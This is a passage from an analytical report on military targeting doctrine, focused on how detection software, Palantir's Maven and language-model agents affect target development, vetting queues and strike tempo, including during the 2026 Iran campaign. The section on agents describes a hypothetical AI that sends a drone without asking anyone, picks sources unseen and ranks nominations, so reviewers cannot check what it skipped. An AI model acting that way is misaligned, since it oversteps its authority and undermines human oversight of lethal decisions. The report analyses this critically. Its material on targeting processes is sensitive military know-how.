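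The target must also matter enough for the commander to reserve sensors and weapons for it or divert them from other targets. By validating the target, the commander accepts the higher risk. Staff must have "fully anticipated and planned" for the target during target development.

For this last condition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have in mind fleeting targets such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, or an enemy leader whose location has just become known. Staff already wanted the leader and lacked only a location. On this reading, a nomination that nobody expected cannot be time-sensitive in the doctrinal sense, however short its window. Staff may still strike it as an unanticipated target, but nobody has weighed the extra risk beforehand. Component commanders can propose time-sensitive targets, and those that the joint force commander turns down may still go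 through dynamic targeting as "component-critical" targets.

In practice people use the term loosely. The U.S. Air Force complains that it has come to cover high-priority targets with no particular deadline, such as a higher headquarters or a communications node, and that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike. It points to a newer term, "JFC-critical target", to separate importance from urgency. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe critical targets as also requiring an immediate response, so the new term may not help much. Software that ranks targets by a single score could spread the same confusion, because an important headquarters that is not moving would rank above a minor target that is about to leave. Staff therefore need separate figures for a target's value and for the time available to strike it.

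### What a fast strike puts at risk

The U.S. Air Force lists the risks that commanders should weigh before ordering a dynamic strike. The crew may hit friendly troops or civilians, or break the law of war or the rules of engagement. Hurried planning may endanger the crew. Two units may attack the same target and waste scarce weapons, or a unit may use an unsuitable weapon and achieve little. A diverted aircraft also abandons its planned mission. According to the Air Force, this is the most common trade-off, and staff should divert an aircraft only if commanders rank the new target above the planned one. Keeping aircraft on call reduces this disruption.

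It also lists two limitations. Staff have less time to work out details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, so the strike can fail or harm people nearby. Aircraft may also go in without the jamming and attacks on air defences that would normally protect them.

Automation would reduce some of these risks more than others. Software can calculate a fuse setting in seconds and warn that another unit has already taken the target. It cannot change the bombs a jet took off with or make a jamming aircraft available when it is 300 kilometres away, and nominating a target faster does not protect a crew from undamaged air defences.

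Commanders can accept such risks for a launcher that is about to fire, but they have much less reason to do so for a target that could have waited. Even for a time-sensitive target, the U.S. Air Force tells the staff running current operations to decide the best time to strike. If an aircraft breaks down on its way to a low-priority target, the Air Force suggests that staff may do best to put the target on a later day's order.

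### Urgency that the attacker creates

A headquarters can feel pressure to strike quickly even when nothing about the target requires it. On an operations floor, a campaign timetable, a quota or an idle aircraft can create much the same sense of urgency as a launcher preparing to fire.

A timetable is the hardest to judge, because some timetables depend on the enemy. The U.S. Air Force describes a bridge that a land commander wants destroyed at a particular moment to trap enemy troops. If the troops advance faster than expected, the bridge becomes urgent although it has stood there for decades. An opening attack can also have a real deadline, since launchers and leaders disperse once the first bombs fall. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. RUSI attributes that pace to data points that had accumulated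 over decades. The attacker chooses the date of an opening attack, so its staff can do the reviews beforehand. If they have only two minutes to review a fixed building on the first night, it is because someone decided months earlier not to review it then.

Quotas create deadlines unrelated to the enemy. If a targeting cell must deliver 100 targets a day and has 80 by early evening, the last 20 are urgent only because the day is ending. Slides from an industry day for the Digital Targeting Web refer to a goal of "XX targets in XX time", and RUSI warns that this goal could displace human judgement.

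Idle aircraft are a more common temptation to use the fast process. A jet arrives over its target, finds that the target has gone, and has fuel for another 40 minutes. The U.S. Air Force recognises the problem and wants staff to have alternates ready for the crew. If an alternate comes from the joint target list and somebody has recently checked it, the jet can strike it without any loss of review. If software nominated it ten minutes ago, the jet's remaining fuel determines how much review the target gets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against simply working through a list of targets or basing decisions on which weapons and aircraft are available.

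To tell the difference, a duty officer can ask whether anyone would launch a fresh aircraft for this target tonight if the jet had to land. The answer for the launcher is yes, and for the warehouse it is almost certainly no. An officer who logs the reason for the hurry, along with the estimated window, gives an auditor something to check later. (Whether the law excuses haste that the attacker brought about is a separate question.)

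### "Planned dynamic" strikes against Islamic State

Headquarters were looking for ways around the slow process before software began to nominate targets in bulk. Beckett, a US Air Force reserve officer writing at the Air War College, interviewed five officers who had seen the deliberate cycle used in the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Four of them thought it had been too slow (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, 2020).

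The officers complained mostly about staffing and approvals. Analysts could not keep up with the incoming intelligence. Drones and other sensors were so scarce that generals regularly had to decide who got them. Early in the campaign, the US regional command vetted targets from nearly 7,000 miles away. One officer counted at least seven organisations that each target had to pass through, and another said that different bodies repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the collateral damage estimate.

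The strike cell's answer was a process it called "Planned Dynamic". According to Beckett, it circumvented joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours. That figure comes from a single interview with Major General Andrew Croft, who also said that approval for the choice of weapon could take weeks. Beckett does not describe which checks the cell kept, so it is unclear how carefully the cell examined each target in those three hours.

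Three hours is nine times a launcher's 20-minute window, so the new process probably served targets that would stay put for an afternoon or a few days. That was long enough for a thorough review but too short for seven organisations to conduct reviews in turn. Fixing the queue of reviews would have worked as well as moving targets to a new process. Several reviews of the same intelligence are not several times as safe as one, so a cell could have kept one good review and dropped the repeats with little loss.

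The case shows that staff will bypass a slow process even when no machine prompts them to. It also complicates the explanation that logistics sets the pace of deliberate targeting, because Beckett traced the delay over Iraq and Syria to target development, the kind of work that software can speed up. He recommends that joint doctrine adopt Planned Dynamic as a third type of targeting once it has proved viable. Writing the process down would at least give it standards that an inspector could apply. He also suggests that automatic target recognition, software that identifies objects in sensor data, could speed up vetting or perhaps abolish it. Without vetting, deliberate targeting would lose the check that dynamic targeting already lacks.

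### The case for speed against a peer

The Islamic State campaign was small compared with the wars that now worry NATO planners. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, argues that the alliance could not cope with a war against an equally strong opponent. Over Libya in 2011 it struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day, which Hart blames on the targeting system as well as a shortage of aircraft. A major war would require hundreds a day. Trained targeting staff are too few and take too long to accredit, so Hart wants automation to increase capacity more than tenfold without adding people.

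Hart also argues that an enemy such as Russia would attack headquarters, satellites and data links. A Swedish corvette, a Norwegian fighter and Finnish troops in the Baltic might have to find and strike targets together while cut off from their commands. Hart therefore wants computing power and authority at the front. He proposes a "command rheostat" that keeps strategic targets under close human control and lets machines direct attacks on targets such as artillery, which he thinks forces will have to engage faster than people can decide.

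Hart, a retired air vice-marshal who spent more than 30 years in Royal Air Force intelligence, now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends. That interest does not make him wrong, but his two arguments support different conclusions.

The Libya figures concern volume. A force that must strike 300 targets a day needs many reviews in progress at once, but that does not make each target urgent. Many of the 300 would be bridges, rail yards, depots and command bunkers whose positions are known in peacetime, and Hart himself calls for systematic preparation of such targets. The urgent targets are guns that move after firing, radars that switch on briefly, and launchers, and the case for speed is good for these.

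The argument about communications is harder to answer. When a ship cannot reach its headquarters, R has no upper limit, and its captain must either decide with what is on board or let the target go. Commanders can prepare by reviewing likely targets and setting limits on civilian harm before communications fail, but they cannot review unforeseen targets in advance.

RUSI reaches a similar view on delegation. At hundreds of strikes a day, ministers and senior officers could not follow each one as they did in counter-terrorism operations, so mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most of them. RUSI acknowledges that some of those commanders will cause significant civilian harm. Four defence and technology companies supported the research, although the paper is more sceptical about speed than its funding might suggest.

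### What compression costs

The most direct drawback of the fast process is that reviewers have less time to notice mistakes. The Digital Targeting Web's team lists among its principles that assurance, legal checks, ethics and security must accelerate tempo. RUSI replies that safeguards by their nature slow a process. Any check does take longer than no check, but an automated comparison with the no-strike list is faster than a manual one, and a review that staff completed in peacetime takes no time from a 20-minute window. The principle makes sense for checks that staff can automate or finish early, but for a judgement about what a building is used for, it amounts to telling reviewers to think faster.

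Speed can also lead a force to choose less valuable targets. RUSI cites some evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can draw sensors away from more valuable targets such as supply hubs. Software is good at finding crews that transmit, and they are exposed only briefly, so striking them will often seem like the next task. A force that mostly reacts to detections may wear the enemy down without defeating it. NATO's doctrine favours attacking the drones' supply chain, or the railways and bridges that bring the crews within range. Those targets can wait for a review, and hitting them might reduce the number of urgent targets.

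A hurried force is also easier to fool. An enemy can produce false radio and radar signals cheaply, and the force may waste a missile on each one its staff fail to check. Allies whose systems do not share data may strike the same target twice, or one may bomb a site that another has marked as off limits because of the risk to civilians.

It is unknown how often compressed reviews have led to wrongful strikes, and RUSI notes that there is little detailed public data on whether recent digital targeting included enough checks. Some of the British practitioners RUSI interviewed doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, because their enemies do not observe them. The war in Iran caused widespread civilian harm, including the strike on a school in Minab, but the Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection offices. RUSI finds it difficult to separate the toll from those cuts, so the war is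 weak evidence about the effect of speed alone.

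## Building a target from a machine detection

Whichever route staff choose, someone has to turn a detection into a target before a commander can judge whether to strike it. An object-detection model gives them little to start from. It might process drone footage of the edge of a town and produce only "vehicle, 0.87 confidence" and a pair of coordinates. During target development, staff have to establish what the vehicle is, what it does for the enemy and what destroying it would achieve.

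The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) cover target development in more detail than joint doctrine, which the Joint Chiefs revised in 2018 to match the standards. A Department of Defense instruction that also cites a December 2019 law still refers to the standards, though commands may since have received a newer edition. When the 230-page document became public, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlighted its bold-type warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

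### What full development requires

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to study the enemy system before any single object in it, as they did with the fuel depot. The commander's objectives determine which system the analysts study, so every target this process produces is linked to an objective. With a machine detection, staff start instead with an object and its coordinates, and must find out whether it belongs to any system they care about.

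The standards also specify what each stage of target development must include. The basic stage covers a target's identity, location, function and, for most types of target, its significance to the enemy. The intermediate stage adds a description that distinguishes the target from similar objects, a fuller account of what it does, the critical elements it needs to work, the sources, and a statement of what the staff expect a strike to achieve. In the advanced stage, which normally follows validation, staff choose weapons and aimpoints (the exact points to hit) and estimate the collateral damage.

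The expectation statement probably takes the most thought. Its author has to say how the loss of the target would affect the enemy's system, how large the effect would be, how long the enemy would need to recover, what military or political advantage or disadvantage would follow, and how the enemy would react. In a sample folder for a communications and radar site, the expected effect is a 15% drop in the enemy's early-warning capability. The site would recover in three to six weeks, but mobile radars could replace it in seven to ten days. A commander who reads this can decide whether weakening early warning for little more than a week is enough.

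### The vehicle's folder, field by field

An electronic target folder has eight categories: a heading, a summary of the target, supporting materials such as imagery, the analysis behind the choice of weapon, assessment after a strike, associated and neighbouring targets, the commander's objectives, and related notes. The table shows the main fields that staff complete before a strike, using the vehicle as an example.

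| Field | Software fills | Software can draft | Software cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A record number and the label "vehicle" | A list of earlier sightings that may match | Whether they match, unless the vehicle has distinctive marks |
| Location | Coordinates and the time of the image | Usual routes, from past tracks | Where the vehicle will be when a weapon arrives |
| Function | Nothing | A likely use, from the make of vehicle | What it is carrying, and for whom |
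| Significance | Nothing | A paragraph about vehicles of this kind | Whether the enemy would miss this one |
| Description | Size, colour and a picture | Features that set it apart from similar vehicles | Anything the sensor cannot see |
| Functional characterisation | Nothing | A summary of its stops and of reports that mention it | Why it made those stops |
| Expectation | Nothing | Estimates from a study of enemy transport, if analysts have written one | How the enemy will in fact react |
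| Critical elements | Nothing | Engine, cab and cargo | Which of them matters for the objective |
| Sources | Sensor, image and model version | References to related reports | Whether an informant lied |
| Civilian surroundings | Distances to mapped buildings | Likely occupancy by time of day | Who is in the cab or the nearest house |
| Intelligence gain or loss | Nothing | A list of known sensors watching the vehicle | What another agency learns by leaving it alone |
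| Weapon and aimpoint | A rough position | Weapon options | Whether the position is exact enough, until a certified analyst measures it |
| Collateral damage estimate | Nothing | A first calculation for each weapon | Whether people have moved since the last image |

A detection score of 0.87 means at best that about 87 of every 100 detections with that score really are vehicles. It is no evidence that the detected object is military. If the enemy uses one in 50 vehicles in the district, the chance that the software has found one of them is about 0.87 × 0.02, or 1.7%, until someone looks further. The target folder has a separate confidence field for the reliability of each written statement. An analyst has to select the value by hand, and the default is "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A programmer who copied the 0.87 into that field would be recording confidence about the object's shape as confidence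 about its function.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require staff to link every piece of equipment in the database to another target, such as a unit or a facility, so that no equipment is "orphaned". A newly detected vehicle has no such link. The rule exists to support data automation, but it is also useful because someone has to say whose vehicle it is. Software that links each vehicle to the nearest known enemy site would meet the requirement without adding any evidence of whose vehicle it is.

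The entries on civilian surroundings have a similar weakness. Before vetting, staff must write at least "none identified at this time" about collateral damage concerns and about the intelligence they would lose by striking. A folder with neither entry counts as incomplete, but a template can put the phrase into every record automatically, so a later reader cannot tell whether anyone searched the area.

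A target folder can have every field filled in and still describe two different objects. In the sample folder for equipment, the significance field concerns an intercontinental ballistic missile, while the description is of a Cisco router. The fictional votes below record that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed. This is presumably an editing slip in a training example, but a check that only looked for empty fields would pass it. A person who read both fields would notice the mismatch, and a language model that compared them would also detect it. Such comparisons are one of the better uses for such a model.

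### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, is the US military's main example of software that helps turn detections into strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. At least 21 software and AI companies took part.

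Maven brings in images from commercial and military satellites along with data from other sensors, and users can connect sources that its designers had not planned for. Soldiers choose computer-vision algorithms to highlight images that may show military objects. Intelligence analysts review those images and pass candidates to the people who choose targets. The software then sends the request for approval up the chain of command, sends the task to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessment. A map shows friendly forces and targets. Without Maven, soldiers collect the data, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand, and they can make errors each time they pass something on.

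Maven is strongest on the location, description, sources and assessment parts of the target folder. Probasco deliberately omits operational details, so outsiders cannot tell when, or whether, a user must record a target's function and the expected effect. In the exercises, staff do filter candidates down to lawful, valid targets. MeriTalk (2024) reported a speech in which the corps' General John Cogbill gave a shorter version. Soldiers take in data, run AI to identify potential targets and pass them digitally to a shooter. He was describing an early form of the exercise to a conference, so his summary is weak evidence that anyone skipped target development. But he said the aim was to shorten the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and working out why a target matters lengthens it.

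Soldiers also told Probasco's team that they had noticed one algorithm becoming less accurate when the weather changed, and that the developers quickly improved it. A score of 0.87 may therefore be less reliable on snow imagery than on summer imagery, and a folder that records only the score will not show the difference.

### Twenty people and two thousand

In the best-known result from the exercises, the corps, according to Probasco, used a cell of about 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war in Iraq that began in 2003. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

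She gives no performance measure or footnote for the claim, which could refer to targets per day, the time from detection to firing, or something else. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. The people who set out those targets already know what they are, so nobody has to find out what a truck is doing for the enemy or who lives next door. The two numbers may also count different people, since one is the size of a cell and the other seems to include those who supported it.

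Most of Probasco's interviewees had built, overseen or used the system. Even so, a large saving is plausible, because much of a big headquarters' work is moving images and requests between offices, and Maven automates that. Software is much less likely to have replaced the people who understood the enemy's supply system.

Army leaders also want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention (20 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 minutes). That is plenty of time to reject a cowshed that the software has mistaken for a bunker, but hardly enough to read an expectation statement, let alone write one.

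### Users and language models in late 2026

Maven has since spread well beyond one corps. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from a conference where Pentagon officials spoke, says Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, linked the growth to the war with Iran. The Pentagon is also extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau, so the total probably includes many people who never develop a target.

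At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In Harper's account, he did not say how many of those targets software had found and how many already had folders. RUSI attributed the pace of the opening attack to data gathered over decades, so the figure is better evidence of how many strikes the system can handle than of how well it nominates targets.

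Language models came to this work later than object detection, and they do a different job. A vision model recognises a vehicle in an image, while suppliers advertise language models for drafting reports, briefings and explanations. Palantir, for example, says that users of its MetaConstellation platform can question the system in plain English. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) complain that debates about military AI treat these kinds of system as the same thing, and that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. A vision model may mistake a tanker lorry for a launcher, while a language model is more likely to give a plausible but wrong reason why the lorry matters.

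It is not clear which language model Maven's users had by late 2026. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) cites the use of such models in the war on Iran, and a March 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense, as signs of how widely the US military uses them. Harper does not name a model. An auditor would need to know which one was used, since two models can infer different functions for the same vehicle from the same reports. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already require information about the author for targets on a list, so staff could enter the model and its version in that part of the folder, beside the responsible analyst's name.

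### From a reason to a type

The standards allow shorter development for some targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exempt military units, personnel and equipment that clearly perform a military function by their nature and purpose from intermediate development and vetting. This is sensible for a tank, which has no civilian use.

With a detector, however, the label can decide whether the exemption applies. If the software labels an object "vehicle", analysts must produce a functional characterisation and an expectation statement. If a new version of the model labels the same object "military truck", a hurried staff can treat both as unnecessary, although they know no more about it than before. Many armies use the same trucks as farmers and builders, and for those vehicles analysts still need intermediate development to establish the function, because the type alone does not show it.

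Staff can fill in every field and still give reasons that apply only to the type of target. Suppose the commander has put supply trucks on a list of priority types. When the software matches a detection to the list, it inserts a standard paragraph stating that supply trucks sustain the enemy's front line and that losing them would reduce its ammunition stocks. All 300 folders that week contain this paragraph. It is true of supply trucks in general, so reviewers cannot use it to tell one vehicle from another.

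Destroying one more truck may not reduce the enemy's deliveries. If the enemy has 400 trucks and needs 250, losing the first 150 does not reduce deliveries, provided that it has enough drivers and fuel and can move the spare trucks to where it needs them. Destroying the whole fleet might still be worthwhile, but that argument belongs in the analysis of the enemy's transport system, with an estimate of how many trucks forces must destroy and whether they can do it faster than the enemy replaces them. A commander who has that analysis can reasonably treat each confirmed military truck as part of one plan.

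Stock answers in target folders predate software. In four of the five sample folders in the 2016 standards, the question about military or political advantage has the same answer, that it is "currently unknown". The samples illustrate a format and do not show what real folders contain. But if staff copy them, they will leave unanswered the question that matters most when weighing the strike against civilian harm, and a language model trained on those folders would learn to do the same.

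### What more sources can add

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that a thin target folder often meant analysts had no time to search. Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer who now advises the defence industry, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that fusing data from many sensors will greatly shorten the time it takes to establish a target's function, especially when there are many targets.

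An analyst with one drone image of the vehicle at the edge of town might need days to request radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports from different offices. Software that can search all of them might report within minutes that the vehicle has stopped at a known ammunition depot on three nights, that a patrol photographed it with a military number plate, and that a local business owns the warehouse where it parks. That would give the analyst evidence for the function field and a lead on who else uses the building. The search could also clear the vehicle, for example by showing that it delivers bread to the same street every morning.

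The benefit of several sources depends on whether they are independent. Take the earlier assumption that one vehicle in 50 works for the enemy, which gives starting odds of 1 to 49. Suppose three reports arrive, each ten times as likely to appear if the vehicle is military as if it is not. If they are independent, the odds become 1,000 to 49, a probability of about 95%. But if one informant's tip sent the drone, prompted the patrol's note and put the vehicle in the database, the three reports count as only one. The odds are then 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%, even though the target folder still lists three sources.

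Crifasi reports a related problem from a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, which rejected one simple statistical method for targeting because it treats facts such as speed, altitude and heading as unrelated. The study also dismissed methods that cannot explain their results, a flaw he regards as both a legal and a technical obstacle. His own claim about the speed of targeting is a forecast, and he offers no measurements of target folders before and after fusion. He wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene.

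He is also wary of general-purpose language models. In Army usage, to "destroy" a target means to leave it unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission, but a general model may take the word to mean physical damage. Current models can probably give the correct definition. Estimating how long the enemy would take to repair a particular site is harder, because that depends on spare parts and crews that may not appear in any report.

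### Agents that draft and rank nominations

Older fusion software merges data in ways its programmers fixed in advance. An agent built on a language model can plan its own steps, use tools such as databases and sensors, examine the results and try again until it determines that it has met its goal. Davidovic argues that four features make such agents attractive for this work: initiative, interpretation, the pursuit of goals and a memory that changes as they work. She argues that these features also leave human judgement with no real effect in the parts of the process where agents operate.

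Suppose a commander types a request to find out what is supplying an enemy battalion. An AI agent divides the request into smaller tasks and, without asking anyone, sends a drone to follow a truck. It reads a patrol report and an intercepted message and concludes that both refer to the truck. It gives more weight to the radar than to the camera because the radar was right last week. When it judges the evidence sufficient, it writes the truck's functional characterisation and places it third in a list of 40 nominations.

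An officer who opens the folder can check the text against the sources listed there, but will find it much harder to notice a source that the agent never consulted, another truck that it followed for ten minutes and dropped, or a weak reason for ending the search. When a plain detection leaves the function field blank, an analyst has to find the answer, but when the agent's draft has already filled it in, the analyst needs a reason to doubt it. Ranking also affects which targets get reviewed, because reviewers who run out of time at number 25 never see the other 15.

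Davidovic concludes that nobody can justifiably use agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings under current or foreseeable conditions. She also considers them incompatible with the human judgement that states have called for in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and at the REAIM summits on military AI. She rejects a ban as unrealistic and discusses ways of reducing the risk.

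She argues from how agents work, since there is little public evidence of what they have done in targeting, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. Her main comparison is Lattice, a command platform from the defence company Anduril, though she finds no public evidence that a language model runs it. The Pentagon's intentions are clearer. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and soon afterwards the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

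Commanders have always depended on other people's interpretation. A junior analyst also decides which reports to read and when to stop, and rarely writes down what they ignored. An agent could log every search and discarded source, which would give an auditor a better record after the event than the analyst's memory. Before a strike, though, a commander can ask the analyst what else the truck might be, and the analyst may have doubts they never wrote down. The agent will answer the same question fluently, but its answer may be newly composed rather than an account of how it reached its original assessment.

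The argument seems weaker for routine work. In Davidovic's example, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38, and an agent could recognise that it is one vehicle and avoid opening two records. Sometimes there will be two trucks, but an analyst can check that by looking at the pictures. A truck's purpose is harder to check, and that is where the agent's draft has the most influence. Analysts could protect their own judgement by writing the function field before they see the draft, but that would take several minutes for each target and use up much of the time the agent had saved.

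## Reviewing nominations that arrive faster than boards can meet

Software can draft a target folder in minutes, but the people who approve targets read no faster than before. They vet, validate and coordinate targets, and the US procedures for this work suit far fewer targets than software can nominate.

### The order of the checks

A nomination first gets an independent check for completeness. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff return incomplete entries with detailed feedback and add complete ones to the candidate list. The command can then ask the intelligence agencies to vet them. Four normally vote: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The command may invite others, such as the Treasury,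 but does not need their votes.

The agencies judge nine elements of the folder, including the target's location, function and significance, the expected effect of a strike, and the sources. Each agency votes only on accuracy, within its own field, and not on whether to attack, which is decided during validation. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it lacks expertise or evidence. Nobody may change the intelligence in the folder during the session, so all the agencies judge the same text.

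Staff may not count a missing vote as an abstention. They must record that the agency did not reply, document their attempts to get an answer, and tell the commander or whoever validates the target. This makes it harder to clear a queue by treating a missing reply as consent.

The agencies that vet targets normally have ten working days to answer. A command can ask for an expedited vote within 48 hours, but it has to give a specific reason, such as how soon it expects to strike. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough. Each session should cover about 20 targets, and a command that submits more has to justify it. In the same standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders against skipping vetting, but their 2018 doctrine calls for vetting only in risky cases.

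Operations staff and lawyers handle validation. A legal adviser makes a recommendation on each candidate target, and the commander, or a general or admiral acting for the commander, decides. Approval for planning puts the target on the joint target list or the restricted target list. A later approval for attack puts it on the prioritised list for a particular period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the two approvals because conditions around a target, such as the risk to civilians, change constantly and should not keep a valid target out of the plans. A headquarters with 5,000 validated targets may therefore have approved none of them for attack.

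The joint targeting coordination board meets near the end of the sequence. Its members need enough rank and experience to speak for their component or directorate. Before it meets, a working group of more junior officers can go through the lists, and staff settle most disputes. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the board should not get too involved in tactical decisions, although the commander can delegate validation to it. If the board spent a whole hour on a list of 400 targets, it would have nine seconds for each, which is too little to make up for folders that nobody read earlier.

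### Individual, batch and exception review

In target-by-target review, the reviewer opens each folder and must approve the target before it goes forward. In batch review, one decision covers many targets, which the reviewer may see only as a list or a set of summaries. In review by exception, every target goes forward unless a person objects or a rule flags it, and the reviewer opens only the flagged folders.

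US procedures already combine individual, batch and exception review. The agencies receive targets in groups of about 20 but vote on each one. The commander approves a period's prioritised list as a batch. The board works largely by exception, handling the issues that staff could not settle. Batch and exception review are reasonable at that stage because somebody should already have examined each target individually, but they become dangerous when they replace that examination.

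When reviewers run out of time, unread folders stay in the queue under target-by-target review but go forward under review by exception. On a busy night, review by exception therefore produces more approvals instead of a longer queue.

Even if few nominations are wrong, a large batch is likely to contain at least one wrong target. If one nomination in 20 is wrong, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a batch of 50 has a 92% chance. An officer who could only accept or refuse whole batches ought to refuse most of them, and would soon come under pressure to stop refusing. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on pilots who supervise armed drones, describes a hypothetical case in which a drone's AI rapidly lists targets, one of them is a civilian aircraft, and the pilot may overlook the mistake in the rush. An officer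 reviewing 50 summaries on a screen could miss an error in much the same way.

### Ten reviewers and 400 nominations

A hypothetical headquarters with ten reviewers on duty around the clock has 240 reviewer-hours a day. If a proper review takes two hours, the reviewers can handle 120 targets a day. Keeping those ten posts filled takes 42 people on 40-hour weeks.

If software raises nominations to 400 a day and the reviewers still spend two hours on each, the backlog grows by 280 a day. After a week, 1,960 nominations are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait more than 16 days. To clear every nomination on the day it arrives, the reviewers would have to cut their time on each to 36 minutes. That cut can happen without an order, simply because a commander asks every evening why the queue is so long.

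Giving all 400 nominations two hours would take 800 reviewer-hours a day, which means 34 posts and about 140 people on 40-hour weeks.

Delays begin before nominations exceed capacity, because they arrive in bursts. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average number of folders waiting or under review is

ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use. At 50% the average is one folder, at 90% it is nine, and at 95% it is 19. Ten reviewers sharing a queue would keep folders moving faster, but they would also have little slack if they were busy 95% of the time.

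Vetting would come under even more strain. If all 400 daily nominations went to the agencies, they would fill 20 sessions every day. The number of open folders equals the daily arrivals multiplied by the days each one stays open, so with ten working days, or about 14 calendar days, the agencies would have 5,600 folders open at once. Even with expedited votes, they would have 800. Selective vetting is the only realistic policy at this scale, so a command's rule for choosing which targets to vet matters a great deal.

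Two hours is a guess at the average review time. A tank in an open field may need five minutes, and a telephone exchange may need two days. If 300 of the 400 nominations are tanks in open fields, they take 25 reviewer-hours, which leaves more than two hours for each of the other 100. A headquarters could therefore keep up with many easy nominations but fall behind on far fewer hard ones.

### The strike rate over Iran

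The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best public example of high-tempo targeting. According to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the third week they were striking 300 to 500 a day.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, published running totals that start slightly lower. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported the totals for the first three days. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of the war's early cost, gives the total for just under 100 hours, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives the total for ten days. The later figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and from Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One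 Month of Iran Campaign* (2026).

| Point in the campaign | Targets struck so far | Approximate daily rate since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 900 | 900 |
| 48 hours | 1,200 | 300 |
| 72 hours | 1,700 | 500 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 260 |
| 10 days | Over 5,000 | 510 |
| 23 March | Over 10,000 | 360 |
| One month | Over 12,300 | 300 |

These are US strikes only. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action, conservatively estimated the combined US and Israeli pace at 1,000 targets a day in the first days.

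None of these numbers measures how fast targets were nominated. CSIS attributes the first day's strikes to Central Command's long-standing target list, so staff had identified those targets before the war. CSIS thinks staff probably added targets more slowly as the original list ran out, because they had to identify new ones, validate them and plan the attacks. It also gives aircraft maintenance and crew rest as reasons for the steadier pace, so 300 to 500 a day doesn't measure how fast staff could develop targets.

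The number of new targets depends on the length of the original list, which is not public. If the list held 4,000 targets that forces later struck, staff had to develop about 8,300 more during the month, or roughly 270 a day. If it held 10,000, they needed only about 75 a day. At two hours per target, the ten reviewers in the illustration could handle 75 a day but not 270.

Software's contribution to the tempo is also uncertain. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) says the Maven Smart System produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day and that people still made the decisions. A strike option is not necessarily a new nomination. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on Maven's performance in the war, and Newsmax's account of the system's role is an assumption.

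An analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, found that the target list also increasingly included objects with both military and civilian uses. The 2018 doctrine specifically lists possible dual use as a reason for vetting. Reviewers may therefore have had more work in the third week than on the first night, even with fewer strikes a day.

### Too much trust and too little

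Reviewers with 36 minutes for a folder have to rely on the software for much of what they believe about it. They can rely on the software more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when that advice is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

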